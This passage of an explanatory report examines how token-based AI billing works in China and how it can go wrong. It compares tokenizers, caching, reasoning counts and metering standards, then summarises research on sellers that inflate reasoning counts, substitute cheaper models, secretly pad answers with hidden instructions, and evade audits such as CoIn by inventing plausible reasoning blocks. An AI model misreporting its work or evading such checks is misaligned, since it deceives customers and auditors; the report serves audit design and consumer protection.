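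Comparing the prices of different companies' credits doesn't help either. A thousand of Alibaba Cloud's Credits cost 3.39 yuan and a thousand of Zhipu's points cost about 2.75 yuan, but a point may buy more or less computing than a Credit.

MiniMax's plan gives no number to put into the formula. A subscriber could estimate the allowance by watching the progress bar. If 2 million tokens moved it by 10%, the allowance would be about 20 million tokens. But the bar may move faster for output than for input, and the subscriber can only make the estimate after paying.

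Some sellers describe the allowance as finished work. The 0.01-yuan Qwen card came with 500 points, which DoNews equated to about 50 slide presentations, 160 weekly reports or 20 pictures. DoNews also put the 100,000 cards at about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million each. At 500 points per card, a point would equal about 40,000 tokens. But some buyers could collect 900 points, and if the total assumed 900 per card, a point would equal only about 22,000 tokens.

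Discounts also quickly make price comparisons outdated. Xinhua found a Qwen AI Lite monthly card, listed at 60 yuan, on sale for 39 yuan at the start of November. On 5 November, Li Jie found it for 19.5 yuan.

### Time windows and refunds

Some plans also limit how fast customers can use what they have bought. One developer, which Beijing Daily doesn't name, allows 2,000 points in every five-hour window for models that don't make video. A customer who uses them all in the first hour has to wait four hours for the next 2,000.

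The limit matters most to people who work in bursts. If a plan combined this window with 10,000 points a week, someone who programmed for ten hours every Saturday could use only two windows, or 4,000 points. Each point they used would cost 2.5 times as much as it would for someone who spread the work over the week and used all 10,000.

Sellers probably set such limits because they can't sell tokens the way carriers sell mobile data. Ding Ding, a deputy general manager at China Unicom's data subsidiary, told Xinhua that a mobile network gets cheaper per customer as more people use it, while every token takes chip time and electricity. If a company sells more tokens than its machines can produce at busy times, customers have to queue or accept slower service.

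Buyers have little chance to correct a mistake. Online shoppers in China can usually return goods within seven days without giving a reason, but this didn't apply to the token plans Beijing Daily looked at. Customer service at the MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud shops confirmed they give no refund once a plan is active. When the reporter asked what a plan costing a few dozen yuan could do, several shops had no clear answer. An industry insider recommended trying the free allowance first. That is sensible, but a short trial won't show how quickly a month's work uses up a plan.

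### The same text, more tokens

Business customers usually pay by the token, so they can at least see a unit price. State radio gave the example in *“双11”把词元摆上货架 看不见的商品，账怎么算？* (2026) of one platform that charges 10 yuan per million tokens and another that charges 8. The second is cheaper for a given text only if its model splits that text into less than 25% more tokens than the first platform's model does.

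When two sellers charge the same price per token, the charge for the same text rises in proportion to the number of tokens each seller's tokenizer produces. If one tokenizer turns a set of documents into 1 million tokens and another turns it into 1.2 million, then at 2 yuan per million tokens the first seller charges 2 yuan and the second charges 2.40 yuan, or 20% more.

Ma Shenglong, a manager at China Mobile's computing business in Qinghai province, told Xinhua that token counts for the same text can differ by 20% to 50% between models. He didn't say which models. Arcee, a US model developer, published measurements for five tokenizers in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), using Chinese text from a large collection of web pages. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from its figures.

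| Tokenizer | Chinese characters per token | Tokens per million characters | Cost at 2 yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.54 | 649,000 | 1.30 yuan |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 1.47 | 680,000 | 1.36 yuan |
| Qwen 3 | 1.45 | 690,000 | 1.38 yuan |
| Trinity (Arcee) | 1.38 | 725,000 | 1.45 yuan |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1.29 | 775,000 | 1.55 yuan |

Llama 3 needs 19% more tokens than DeepSeek R1 for the same text, and Qwen 3 needs 6% more. The tokenizer therefore has a fairly small effect on the price for a customer choosing between the two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Arcee had an interest in good results for its own tokenizer, but that tokenizer came fourth, so there is little reason to suspect bias.

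Differences as large as Ma's occur with older tokenizers. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) compared tokenizers on descriptions of programming problems and found between 1.96 and 2.72 Chinese characters per token, so the least efficient tokenizer needed 39% more tokens than the most efficient. An older GLM tokenizer from Zhipu used 8% fewer tokens for the Chinese descriptions than for the English ones, while an older OpenAI tokenizer used 15% more.

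Developers have since added more Chinese tokens to their tokenizers' vocabularies. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found that Kimi K2 used about 42,000 different tokens to encode two megabytes of Chinese, compared with 6,500 for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Among the recent tokenizers it tested, those of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were especially efficient on Chinese.

The amount of text a token covers also depends on the kind of text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) tested ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found that a token covers about 25% more text in an essay than in a technical document. A law firm and an engineering company could therefore get different but correct answers when they compare the same two sellers' prices.

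### How equal prices produce different bills

Caching can affect the price much more than the tokenizer does. Leiphone reported in July that new input can cost up to a hundred times as much as cached input, and that customers of a seller with a poor caching system may unknowingly pay full price for the same text repeatedly.

Reasoning can make an even bigger difference to the output count. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) compared eight systems on a test in which they produced emojis. Grok-4-Fast, a model from xAI, used 124 output tokens per emoji because the count included its reasoning. The other seven averaged between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens.

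Prices can also depend on the time of day. CCTV reported in August that sellers were moving towards more flexible pricing because demand exceeded supply at peak times. DeepSeek, for example, charges double during working hours.

These effects multiply. In this invented case, two sellers both charge the off-peak prices from the first section: 2 yuan per million new input tokens, 0.2 for cached input and 8 for output. With the first seller, a month's work takes 10 million input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 2 million output tokens, half of them reasoning. The second seller differs in four ways, which the table adds one at a time.

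| Case | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| First seller | 21.60 yuan |
| Second seller, with 20% more tokens for the same text | 25.92 yuan |
| It also takes only 40% of input from the cache | 34.56 yuan |
| Its model also uses twice as many reasoning tokens | 44.16 yuan |
| It also charges double at peak times, for half of the work | 66.24 yuan |

The second bill is three times the first, although the basic price lists are identical and neither seller has made a mistake.

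Prices also differ between models, and a metering standard wouldn't change that. In July, output prices ranged from 6 yuan per million tokens for DeepSeek's latest model to more than $100 for the high-performance version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Leiphone reported. Luo Yi of Intellifusion compared this to beef, where cuts have different prices but the butcher weighs them all in the same unit. Token sellers, however, don't yet use a common unit.

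### What a metering standard would have to specify

Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center told Xinhua that China should soon adopt a common way to measure tokens and a standard for converting between counts. He also wanted rules on what sellers disclose and third-party checks.

A standard would first need to fix where tokens are counted. A seller could count the user's own words, the full request that reaches its servers, or everything the model processes after the seller has added its own instructions. In Baidu's weather example, the question was 7 tokens and the full request was 181. Counting everything the model processes comes closest to reflecting the seller's cost, but the customer can't see all of it. A good compromise would be to count everything and list the seller's added tokens on a separate line. The standard would also need to specify whose count applies when a platform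 passes requests to another company's model.

Choosing a tokenizer is harder. The simplest rule for customers would be to calculate all bills with one common tokenizer, whatever each model uses internally, so that a million tokens would mean the same amount of text everywhere. But a seller's costs depend on its own model's tokens, so sellers would have to adjust their prices to the common count. The common vocabulary would also need updates as language changes. Alternatively, a standard could let each seller use its own tokenizer but require it to publish the version and a conversion factor.

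*Inherited Weights* (2026) offers a method that the drafters could adapt. It takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages with the same content, and divides the number of tokens in one language by the number in English. For a Chinese billing standard, the text would stay the same and the tokenizer would change:

conversion factor = tokens with the seller's tokenizer ÷ tokens with a reference tokenizer

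The customer would multiply the advertised price by this factor. With DeepSeek R1 as the reference, Qwen 3 has a factor of 1.06 in Arcee's figures, so a Qwen price of 2 yuan would be equivalent to a DeepSeek price of 2.12 yuan.

One legal text would be a poor sample of what businesses send to models. The drafters would need a mix of essays, technical documents, code and conversations, perhaps with a separate factor for each. They would also have to exclude tokenizers that lose information. *Inherited Weights* found that one Brazilian tokenizer replaced up to half of the text in some scripts with a marker for "unknown", which can make its token count misleadingly low.

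Sellers already publish some of what this would require. DeepSeek lets customers download its tokenizer and count a text's tokens on their own computers. BigModel, Zhipu's developer platform, has an online service that returns the token count for a chosen model. A standard should also require sellers to give notice when they change a tokenizer, because a new one can raise a customer's bill even if the listed prices stay the same.

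The main risk with cached tokens is counting them twice. A seller could report the call from the first section as 6,000 input tokens, including 4,000 cached, or as 2,000 new tokens and 4,000 cached. If a billing program treats all 6,000 as new and then adds the cached ones, the input charge rises from 0.0048 to 0.0128 yuan. The standard would have to choose one reporting format and define when a token counts as cached. It would also have to specify whether the output total includes reasoning tokens, and require sellers to report those tokens separately even if the reasoning text stays hidden.

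Failed calls need their own rules because agents often retry them automatically. A call can fail because the customer sent a faulty request, the seller's server broke down, a content filter stopped the answer or the user cancelled. Suppose 5 out of 100 calls break off halfway through the answer and the software repeats them. If the seller charges for both attempts, the customer pays for 2.5% more output. A seller could reasonably charge when the user cancels, but not when the server fails.

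For images, sound and video, the drafters could require sellers to show the number of images or seconds next to the token count, so that customers could compare the price of a minute of video directly. This would be easier than setting a single rule for converting them into tokens, because models process pictures in different ways and a common rule might soon be out of date.

Rounding can matter for small calls. The sample call in the first section cost 0.0168 yuan. If a seller rounded every call up to the next 0.01 yuan, a million such calls would cost 20,000 yuan instead of 16,800, or 19% more. The standard could prevent this by allowing rounding only on the total bill.

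A tolerance for counting errors is harder to set for output than for input. With a fixed tokenizer, the same input text always gives the same count, so the permitted error for text input could be zero. But a model may build a word in its output from smaller pieces than the tokenizer would use, so the same text can have different token counts. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that one user could pay up to 15% more than another for the same German text as a result. A seller that honestly counted the tokens its model generated could therefore fail a test with a 1% tolerance.

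The drafters could ensure that customers who receive the same text pay the same by basing the count on how the tokenizer normally splits the finished text. The drafters would also need to limit the average error, because a seller with annual sales of 1 billion yuan that always overcounted by 0.9% would gain about 9 million yuan a year while staying within a 1% tolerance.

Finally, customers need a record that lets them use all of this information. MIIT already wants detailed bills, but a standard could specify what they contain: the time of each call, the model and tokenizer version, the number of tokens of each kind, and the price applied. For subscriptions, the record should also include the rate at which credits convert to tokens and any time windows and expiry dates.

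Luo Yi told Leiphone that strict rules at the start could hold back an industry whose technology is still changing, but his company has joined more than thirty others in an initiative to build agreement on standards. His objection applies more to making companies use a common tokenizer than to making them disclose their methods, which they could still change as long as they told customers.

### Billing specifications outside China

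Two international specifications already cover parts of this list. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology spending, publishes FOCUS, a common format for bills. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how software records its own activity, including calls to AI models.

FOCUS began as a format for cloud bills. Version 1.2, from May 2025, added ways to track credits and tokens from purchase to use, according to the FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification*. The project approved the current version, 1.4, on 4 June 2026. Its main additions let a company match detailed usage records to the invoice and see how a seller has corrected earlier charges, according to *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026).

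FOCUS records a million input tokens as a quantity and a unit, with codes for the model and its price. A company that paid in credits can also see the cost in ordinary money. But the seller defines the unit, so two sellers could both follow the format and count the same text differently. The FinOps Foundation acknowledges that token figures rely on what the seller reports.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* distinguishes the kinds of token more precisely, with separate fields for input, output, cached input, input written to the cache, and reasoning. Cached tokens should be counted in the input total and reasoning tokens in the output total. The sample call would therefore appear as 6,000 input tokens, including 4,000 cached, and 1,500 output tokens, including 1,000 for reasoning. This would prevent the double counting described above.

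If a service reports both the tokens used and the tokens it will charge for, the software must record the chargeable number. But the project doesn't specify a tokenizer or check the seller's figures. The rules are also new. Version 1.40 added the cache fields and version 1.41 added the reasoning field, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. In April the project still labelled the token fields as under development, and it has since moved its AI rules to a separate repository.

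| Question | FOCUS 1.4 | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokenizer? | The seller's choice | The seller's choice |
| Do totals include cached and reasoning tokens? | The seller defines what it measures | Yes, with separate fields for each |
| Can customers match usage to an invoice? | Yes | No, it covers usage only |
| Can they convert credits into money? | Yes | No |

The next version of FOCUS, 1.5, should identify tokens and models directly and add a standard price sheet. Flexera, which sells spending-management software, gives December 2026 as the target in its *FinOps X 2026 recap*, but version 1.4 was still current in early December.

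The Linux Foundation, which houses the FinOps Foundation, also announced plans in June for a Tokenomics Foundation to write standards for the cost of AI. None of the thirteen supporters that Flexera names is Chinese. According to CIO Dive, J.R. Storment, the head of the FinOps Foundation, said that how to measure token use and how to standardise prices are open questions.

Chinese drafters could borrow OpenTelemetry's token categories and FOCUS's links between usage and invoices, which would help Chinese companies that sell abroad. The drafters would have to write their own rules for converting between tokenizers, because neither specification has any.

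## Can anyone check that a token count is true?

Customers can check only part of a token bill themselves. The seller runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the bill, and billing formats such as FOCUS record whatever count the seller reports. Customers have the text they sent and received, but they usually can't see the reasoning in between or confirm which model wrote the answer.

### Four ways a bill can be wrong

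The sample call from the first section, with 4,000 cached tokens and 1,500 output tokens (1,000 of them reasoning), cost 0.0168 yuan. Four faults could make a customer overpay for a call like this.

| Fault | Example | Customer pays | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest counting error | The software counts the cached tokens twice, once at full price | 0.0248 yuan | 0.0168 yuan |
| Different split of the same text | The seller reports the 500 visible output tokens as 600 | 0.0176 yuan | 0.0168 yuan |
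| Inflated reasoning | The seller reports 2,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,000 | 0.0248 yuan | 0.0168 yuan |
| Cheaper model under a dearer name | The model's output should cost 2 yuan per million tokens, but the seller charges 8 | 0.0168 yuan | 0.0078 yuan |

The double counting and the inflated reasoning lead to exactly the same total. A software bug could cause any of the four, so a wrong bill doesn't prove dishonesty.

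### Overcharges that researchers have measured

Some of the clearest evidence of wrong bills comes from gateways, which resell access to many companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). They ran the same 25-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each. They then multiplied the token counts each gateway reported by its published prices and compared the result with the actual charge.

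Eight gateways charged the right amount. One overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8% (11.09 instead of 6.81). Tests of other models found overcharges of 9.9%, 15.0% and 15.5%.

These gateways charged more than their own prices and token counts allowed, but the test can't show why. Both GPT-4o errors favoured the gateway. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour the customer, but two cases are too few to show a pattern. The researchers didn't name the gateways, so customers can't use the results to claim refunds.

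The method can miss a wrong count because it starts from the gateway's own figure. One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens for the conversation, 82% more than OpenAI's own service reported, and its charge matched that count exactly. The model may have written longer answers, or the gateway may have used a different model or overcounted the tokens. Seven of the ten gateways billed no tokens at a cached price, which the researchers did not treat as an error.

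Complaints are weaker evidence than these measurements. Lin and colleagues cite a Reddit thread titled "Apparently All Third Party Providers Downgrade", but a user's impression that answers have got worse doesn't show which model wrote them. The 50,000 tokens recorded for "hello" in National Business Daily's test aren't a proven error either.

### Splitting the same text into more tokens

A word can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a seller can report a split with more tokens than the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

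The seller has a reason to overstate the count because its costs depend on the tokens the model generated, while its income depends on the tokens it reports. Competition can strengthen the temptation. If a seller advertises a price 20% below a rival's but reports 25% more tokens for the same answer, it earns as much per answer as the rival and attracts customers who compare only the listed prices.

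One defence is to make sellers publish the probability the model gave each token. Many services use top-p sampling, in which the model chooses each token from a shortlist of the most likely ones. With *p* set at 95%, the shortlist is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a seller reports a token that wasn't on the shortlist, the customer knows the model can't have generated it.

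Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest seller can still overcharge with a shorter split. It can divide a few tokens, check whether the result passes, and report the true split if it doesn't.

The researchers tried this on answers to 600 prompts with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The seller could overcharge by up to 11.2% with *p* at 99%, 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary business use, because the researchers had set the model to write with more randomness than usual, which makes unusual splits more believable. Publishing the probabilities would limit this kind of overcharging but not end it. With *p* at 95%, a customer with a yearly output bill of 1 million yuan could still lose about 18,000 yuan.

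### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for characters instead of tokens. They proved that, under pricing rules that add up a separate price for each token, a seller gains nothing from misreporting how the text was split into tokens only if the charge depends on the characters in the text. "Damascus" has eight letters however the seller divides it, and a customer can count them with a text editor.

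To keep its average profit margin, a seller would convert its price like this:

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

At 8 yuan per million tokens and 1.5 Chinese characters per token, a million Chinese characters would cost about 5.33 yuan. English has about 4 characters per token, so a million English characters would cost about 2 yuan. If a seller charged the same price per character for both, Chinese answers would be less profitable than English ones. The proof allows each character to have its own price, so the seller could charge different rates for Chinese characters and Latin letters.

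The seller's costs would still depend on tokens, so its margin would vary from answer to answer. In the experiments with Llama, between 92.4% and 94.1% of answers remained profitable, depending on the margin the seller started with. The loss-making answers had fewer characters per token than average, as answers in languages other than English often do.

Charging by the character deals with only one of the four faults. A seller can still switch to a cheaper model or make its model write longer answers. It can also exaggerate the length of hidden reasoning, because customers can't see that text to count its characters.

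### A statistical audit, step by step

Where sellers continue to charge by the token, an auditor can test whether they report longer splits than the model really produces. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed such an audit. It works as follows:

1. The seller gives a trusted auditor access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.
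2. The auditor sends a randomly chosen question, and the seller returns the answer with a list of its tokens.
3. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that answer. To do this, the auditor has the model write the same text several times, blocks any token that would change the wording, and corrects for the effect of the blocking.
4. The auditor subtracts this average from the number of tokens the seller reported. The result is the excess.
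5. The auditor updates a running score, which starts at 1.
6. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the seller. If not, the auditor sends another question.

The formula for the score is

new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × excess)

where *λ* controls how strongly each answer affects the score. For Llama-3.2-1B the researchers set it at 0.07. If a seller's excess were exactly one token on every answer, the score would grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 answers. With two extra tokens per answer it would take 23 answers, and with three it would take 16.

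Real answers vary more than this. An honest seller's count is sometimes above the average and sometimes below it, but these differences cancel out over time, so the score doesn't tend to grow. With a limit of 20, the chance of ever flagging an honest seller is at most 5%.

In simulations with small models from three developers, the audit caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers. The researchers also audited an honest seller 150 times for each model, with up to 100 questions each time, and the audit never flagged it. They didn't test a commercial service.

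Chinese platforms such as SiliconFlow sell access to open models, which an auditor can download and run to get the model's probabilities without the seller's help. For a closed model, a regulator would have to order the developer to give the auditor access.

*Token Inflation* (2026) found that a seller could still evade an audit of this statistical type by reporting too many tokens for some answers and too few for others, for a net overcharge of 50.85%. This is possible partly because the score is multiplied after each answer. Suppose a seller reports 10 tokens too many on one answer and 8 too few on the next. The score is multiplied by 1.7 and then by 0.44, so it falls by about a quarter, even though the customer has paid for two extra tokens.

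### Counting reasoning that the customer can't see

Hidden reasoning makes false counts harder to detect because the customer has no text to compare with the bill. It can also make up most of the output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a call with 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could see only 11% of the output.

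That work estimates how long the reasoning should have been. This can expose a greatly inflated count, but a small exaggeration is hard to prove because a model may reason for longer on one attempt than on another.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the seller commit to a record of the reasoning without publishing it. The seller divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

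Next, the seller combines all these lists into one short code, called a Merkle root, and gives it to the auditor. Changing any token afterwards would change the code. If a customer questions the bill, the auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and about 10% of the tokens in each. The seller supplies the numbers for those tokens, and the auditor checks that they are consistent with the code.

This proves only that the tokens were in the seller's record. The seller could have filled the record with meaningless text before making the code, so the auditor also uses two small AI models to test the content. One checks whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other checks whether the block is relevant to the final answer. If the results are poor, the auditor tests more blocks. If no round passes, the auditor flags the seller, and the customer can then ask to see the original reasoning.

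The audit detects heavy padding much more often than light padding. It detected up to 94.7% of cases on average when the seller added three false tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when the seller forged 10% of the tokens.

Honest sellers can also be falsely accused. In separate tests of the two AI models, one wrongly rejected 17.1% of honest token samples and the other 12.1% of honest blocks. The complete audit combines several checks, so its error rate differs and depends on how strict the auditor makes it. A stricter audit catches more padding but also wrongly flags more honest sellers.

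Sellers may also be reluctant to take part because the audit can expose some of the reasoning they often hide to stop competitors from training models on it. In one test, the audit of an honest seller exposed an average of 38% of the blocks in numerical form. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from what the audit revealed, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

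A year later, *Token Inflation* showed how a seller could beat CoIn. The seller could reuse or invent believable blocks of reasoning, which pass the checks on meaning that CoIn added to stop padding. This could inflate the count by an average of 1,469% without detection. At that rate, a customer would pay for almost 15,700 reasoning tokens when the model had generated 1,000.

### A cheaper model under a dearer name

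A seller can count every token correctly and still overcharge by using a cheaper model than the one on the bill. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell leading models in places where the developers don't offer them, such as China. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of the services in depth.

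In the main test, the researchers sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings across the three services, 11 failed. In one case, the answers sold as GPT-5 most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu.

The researchers also tried the method on models whose identity they knew. It wrongly rejected 3% of the services that ran the model they claimed and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false rejection rate, fewer than one of the 24 offerings should have failed by chance, so testing errors alone are unlikely to explain the result.

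But in some failures, the model looked like a more expensive one than the customer had paid for. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A seller has little reason to make that substitution, so the test may sometimes confuse closely related models.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good service either. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint on all three services, but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

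These results are weak evidence about China's licensed sellers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. A telecom carrier or large cloud company has more to lose if it is caught cheating.

Lin and colleagues' gateway tests show why an inspector would need to check the bill and the model separately. The gateway that overcharged by 62.8% seemed to provide the real GPT-4o, since a classifier attributed 90% of its answers to that model. Another gateway billed the exact number of tokens, but the classifier attributed only 47% of its answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98% on OpenAI's own service.

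Sellers can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time or choosing a similar model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that used 80 requests and flagged a completely different model in 78% of trials. It also wrongly flagged 8% of services that used the right model and had only adjusted the randomness of its answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tested a seller that swapped the model on only 10% of requests. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. With 200 requests, the audit caught it 33% of the time in one test and 69% in another. With 400 requests, those rates rose to 62% and 93%. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%.

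### Correct counts of padded answers

A seller can also overcharge without any of the four faults. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied sellers that secretly make the right model write more than it would otherwise. The count is correct and the customer receives every token, but the answer is longer than necessary.

The simplest way to do this is to add a hidden instruction telling the model to explain everything in detail. The researchers tried this and four other methods on four open models. Every method made the answers at least ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A five-yuan job could therefore cost fifty yuan without an obvious fault in the answers.

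The test for padding asks each of 20 questions twice, requesting a longer answer the second time. An honest service then writes much more, but one that already pads its answers has less room to add to them, so their length changes little. In experiments, the test caught padding 85.1% of the time on average, across sellers that padded anything from a few answers to all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average, although the rate reached 7.3% when one model was given an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

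Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services that resell OpenAI models and flagged seven. They don't treat this as proof, because they couldn't see how the services worked. Six of the seven only just reached the score needed for a flag. The researchers had also set up the test on older open models, while all seven services sold newer ones, so a newer model that naturally gives long answers might be flagged without any padding.

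A metering standard wouldn't prevent this, because the token count is accurate. Requiring sellers to disclose any instruction that lengthens answers would address it more directly. Customers can also protect themselves by limiting answer length, though too low a limit will cut off useful answers.

### What an inspector could do

An inspector could check much of a bill with an ordinary customer account and a few hundred test calls.

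The simplest check is for an inspector to send text with a known token count. The seller may add hidden instructions, so the reported input will often be higher than the inspector's own count. The inspector can correct for this by sending the text again with 1,000 extra tokens. If the hidden instructions stay the same, the reported input should rise by about 1,000, whatever their length. Sending an identical request twice would also show whether the seller applies its cache discount.

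Next, the inspector can compare a log of these calls with the bill. For each call, the inspector records how many tokens of each kind the seller reports, then multiplies these counts by the published prices and adds up the results. This check would have caught the 62.8% overcharge. It would also reveal charges for calls the inspector never made.

Signed receipts could make such logs harder to dispute. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system whose audit links each charge to a signed authorisation from the user and a signed receipt from the provider. Producing the receipts adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to a request, which few customers would notice. In tests, the audit rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. But a signature only proves who issued a figure, so a provider could still sign a false count.

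The inspector can also recount the visible answers with the seller's tokenizer. A small difference on one answer may have an innocent cause, but if the seller's count is higher on average over hundreds of answers, the inspector has good reason to ask for the model's probabilities and run the full statistical audit.

Inspectors need more test calls to catch a seller who overcharges only occasionally. If 1% of calls have a wrong charge, 100 random test calls have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 300 calls have a 95% chance. The test account shouldn't look like an inspector's, since a dishonest seller could bill that account correctly and keep overcharging everyone else. Inspectors can also use records that customers saved before the seller knew about the audit, as Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest.

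| Fault | Best check from outside | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Honest counting or billing error | Known test calls, and a comparison of logs with the bill | Rare errors, or errors in features the inspector didn't test |
| Different split of the same text | Recount of visible answers | Small overcharges mixed with undercharges |
| Inflated reasoning | Estimate of a reasonable length | Most moderate inflation |
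| Cheaper model | Fingerprint test | Occasional use of a very similar model |
| Padded answers | Paired questions, one asking for more detail | Padding of only a few answers |

Inflated counts of reasoning tokens are the hardest fault to check from outside. MIIT, unlike outside researchers, could ask the companies it licenses for the hidden reasoning behind an inspector's own test calls. This would expose a seller that had only reported a higher number, but might miss one that had added believable text to its records.

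*Token Inflation* concludes that a check independent of the seller would ultimately need trusted execution, in which protected hardware certifies which program ran and what it produced. The hardware would have to certify both the model and the token counter, because the seller could otherwise feed false text into a certified counter.

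## Is the token a sound unit of value?

The token can work well for settling bills and still be a poor measure of value, because an accurate count doesn't show whether the customer got anything useful for the money. Liu has nevertheless called the token a "value anchor". Sheng Shihao, an adviser to the Zhejiang provincial government, wrote in Zhejiang Daily in October that the NDA also describes it as a unit of metering, settlement and statistics for AI services.

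### The official case

Officials argue that tokens can be measured, priced and traded. Wang Ling and Xu Nuo, two academics at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics, made a detailed case for this in Economic Information Daily on 2 December. They argue that every kind of economy has its own units, such as kilowatt-hours and tonnes in the industrial economy and data traffic in the internet economy. AI services vary so much that buyers and sellers long had to negotiate each project separately, which kept the market small. With tokens, a seller can publish one price and customers can buy as much as they need.

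Token counts already help some businesses plan. Liu Qiao, who runs a company in Guiyang that makes short AI dramas, told CCTV that one second of high-definition video takes roughly 50,000 tokens, or 3 million per minute. A producer can use that rate to estimate the cost of an episode before making it.

The usual comparison is with electricity. Hu Jianbo of the National Data Development Research Institute said in the same report that companies used to need their own "power station" for AI and can now plug in.

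### How far the electricity comparison holds

A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. It is a physical quantity, 3.6 million joules, whether it comes from a coal plant or a solar farm.

A token has no fixed size, because tokenizers split text differently. A common reference tokenizer could correct for that, but it couldn't make tokens equally useful. A kilowatt-hour boils the same amount of water whoever supplies it, but how much a token accomplishes depends on the model. A weak model may use a million tokens on a problem that a better one solves with 20,000.

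The revenue that electricity earns as tokens isn't fixed either. Cheng (2026), in *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities*, cites industry estimates that turning exported electricity into AI services can raise its value by up to 22 times. At that upper limit, a kilowatt-hour worth 0.5 yuan would bring in 11 yuan, but the actual figure depends on the chips, the model and the price customers will pay.

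Supporters of the token accept much of this. Wang and Xu write that China has no system for rating token quality. Hu said equal numbers of tokens can differ completely in value, depending on the model, data and task. Economic Information Daily reported that several speakers at the Guiyang expo said heavy token use doesn't equal business value, including Wei Tao, a vice-president of the financial technology company Ant Group.

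Tokens can differ in value even within one model. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) gives the example of a hidden safety instruction, which may be very important to the service but never appear on the bill. A token at peak hours may cost more without being more useful.

### The cost of a finished task

Customers usually want a finished task, such as a working program or a correct report. The model with the cheapest tokens doesn't always complete the task at the lowest cost, as a comparison of two hypothetical models shows.

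| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | 2 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 0.10 yuan | 0.12 yuan |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Average tokens per finished task | 100,000 | about 22,200 |
| Average cost per finished task | 0.20 yuan | about 0.13 yuan |

The last row comes from this formula:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

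*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI services, uses the same formula to calculate dollars per correct answer. Model B costs three times as much per token as Model A but a third less per finished task. Model A would have to succeed 75% of the time to match Model B's cost per finished task.

The formula assumes that the customer notices every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, model A might always fail on the harder half of the tasks. If a customer gave it 100 tasks and retried the 50 failures once, the bill would be 15 yuan for 50 finished tasks, or 0.30 yuan each. If model B always failed on a tenth of the tasks, the same retry policy would cost about 0.15 yuan per finished task.

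Unnoticed failures can cost far more than the tokens. If each wrong answer later cost 1 yuan to fix, 100 tasks would cost 60 yuan with model A and 22 yuan with model B.

### What tests of real models show

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on practical office tasks such as sorting email and coordinating several online services. Each model attempted 161 general tasks three times. The researchers calculated the cost of each task that a model completed correctly all three times, a stricter measure than the one in the invented example.

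| Model | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Tasks passed three times | Cost per task passed three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142,000 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
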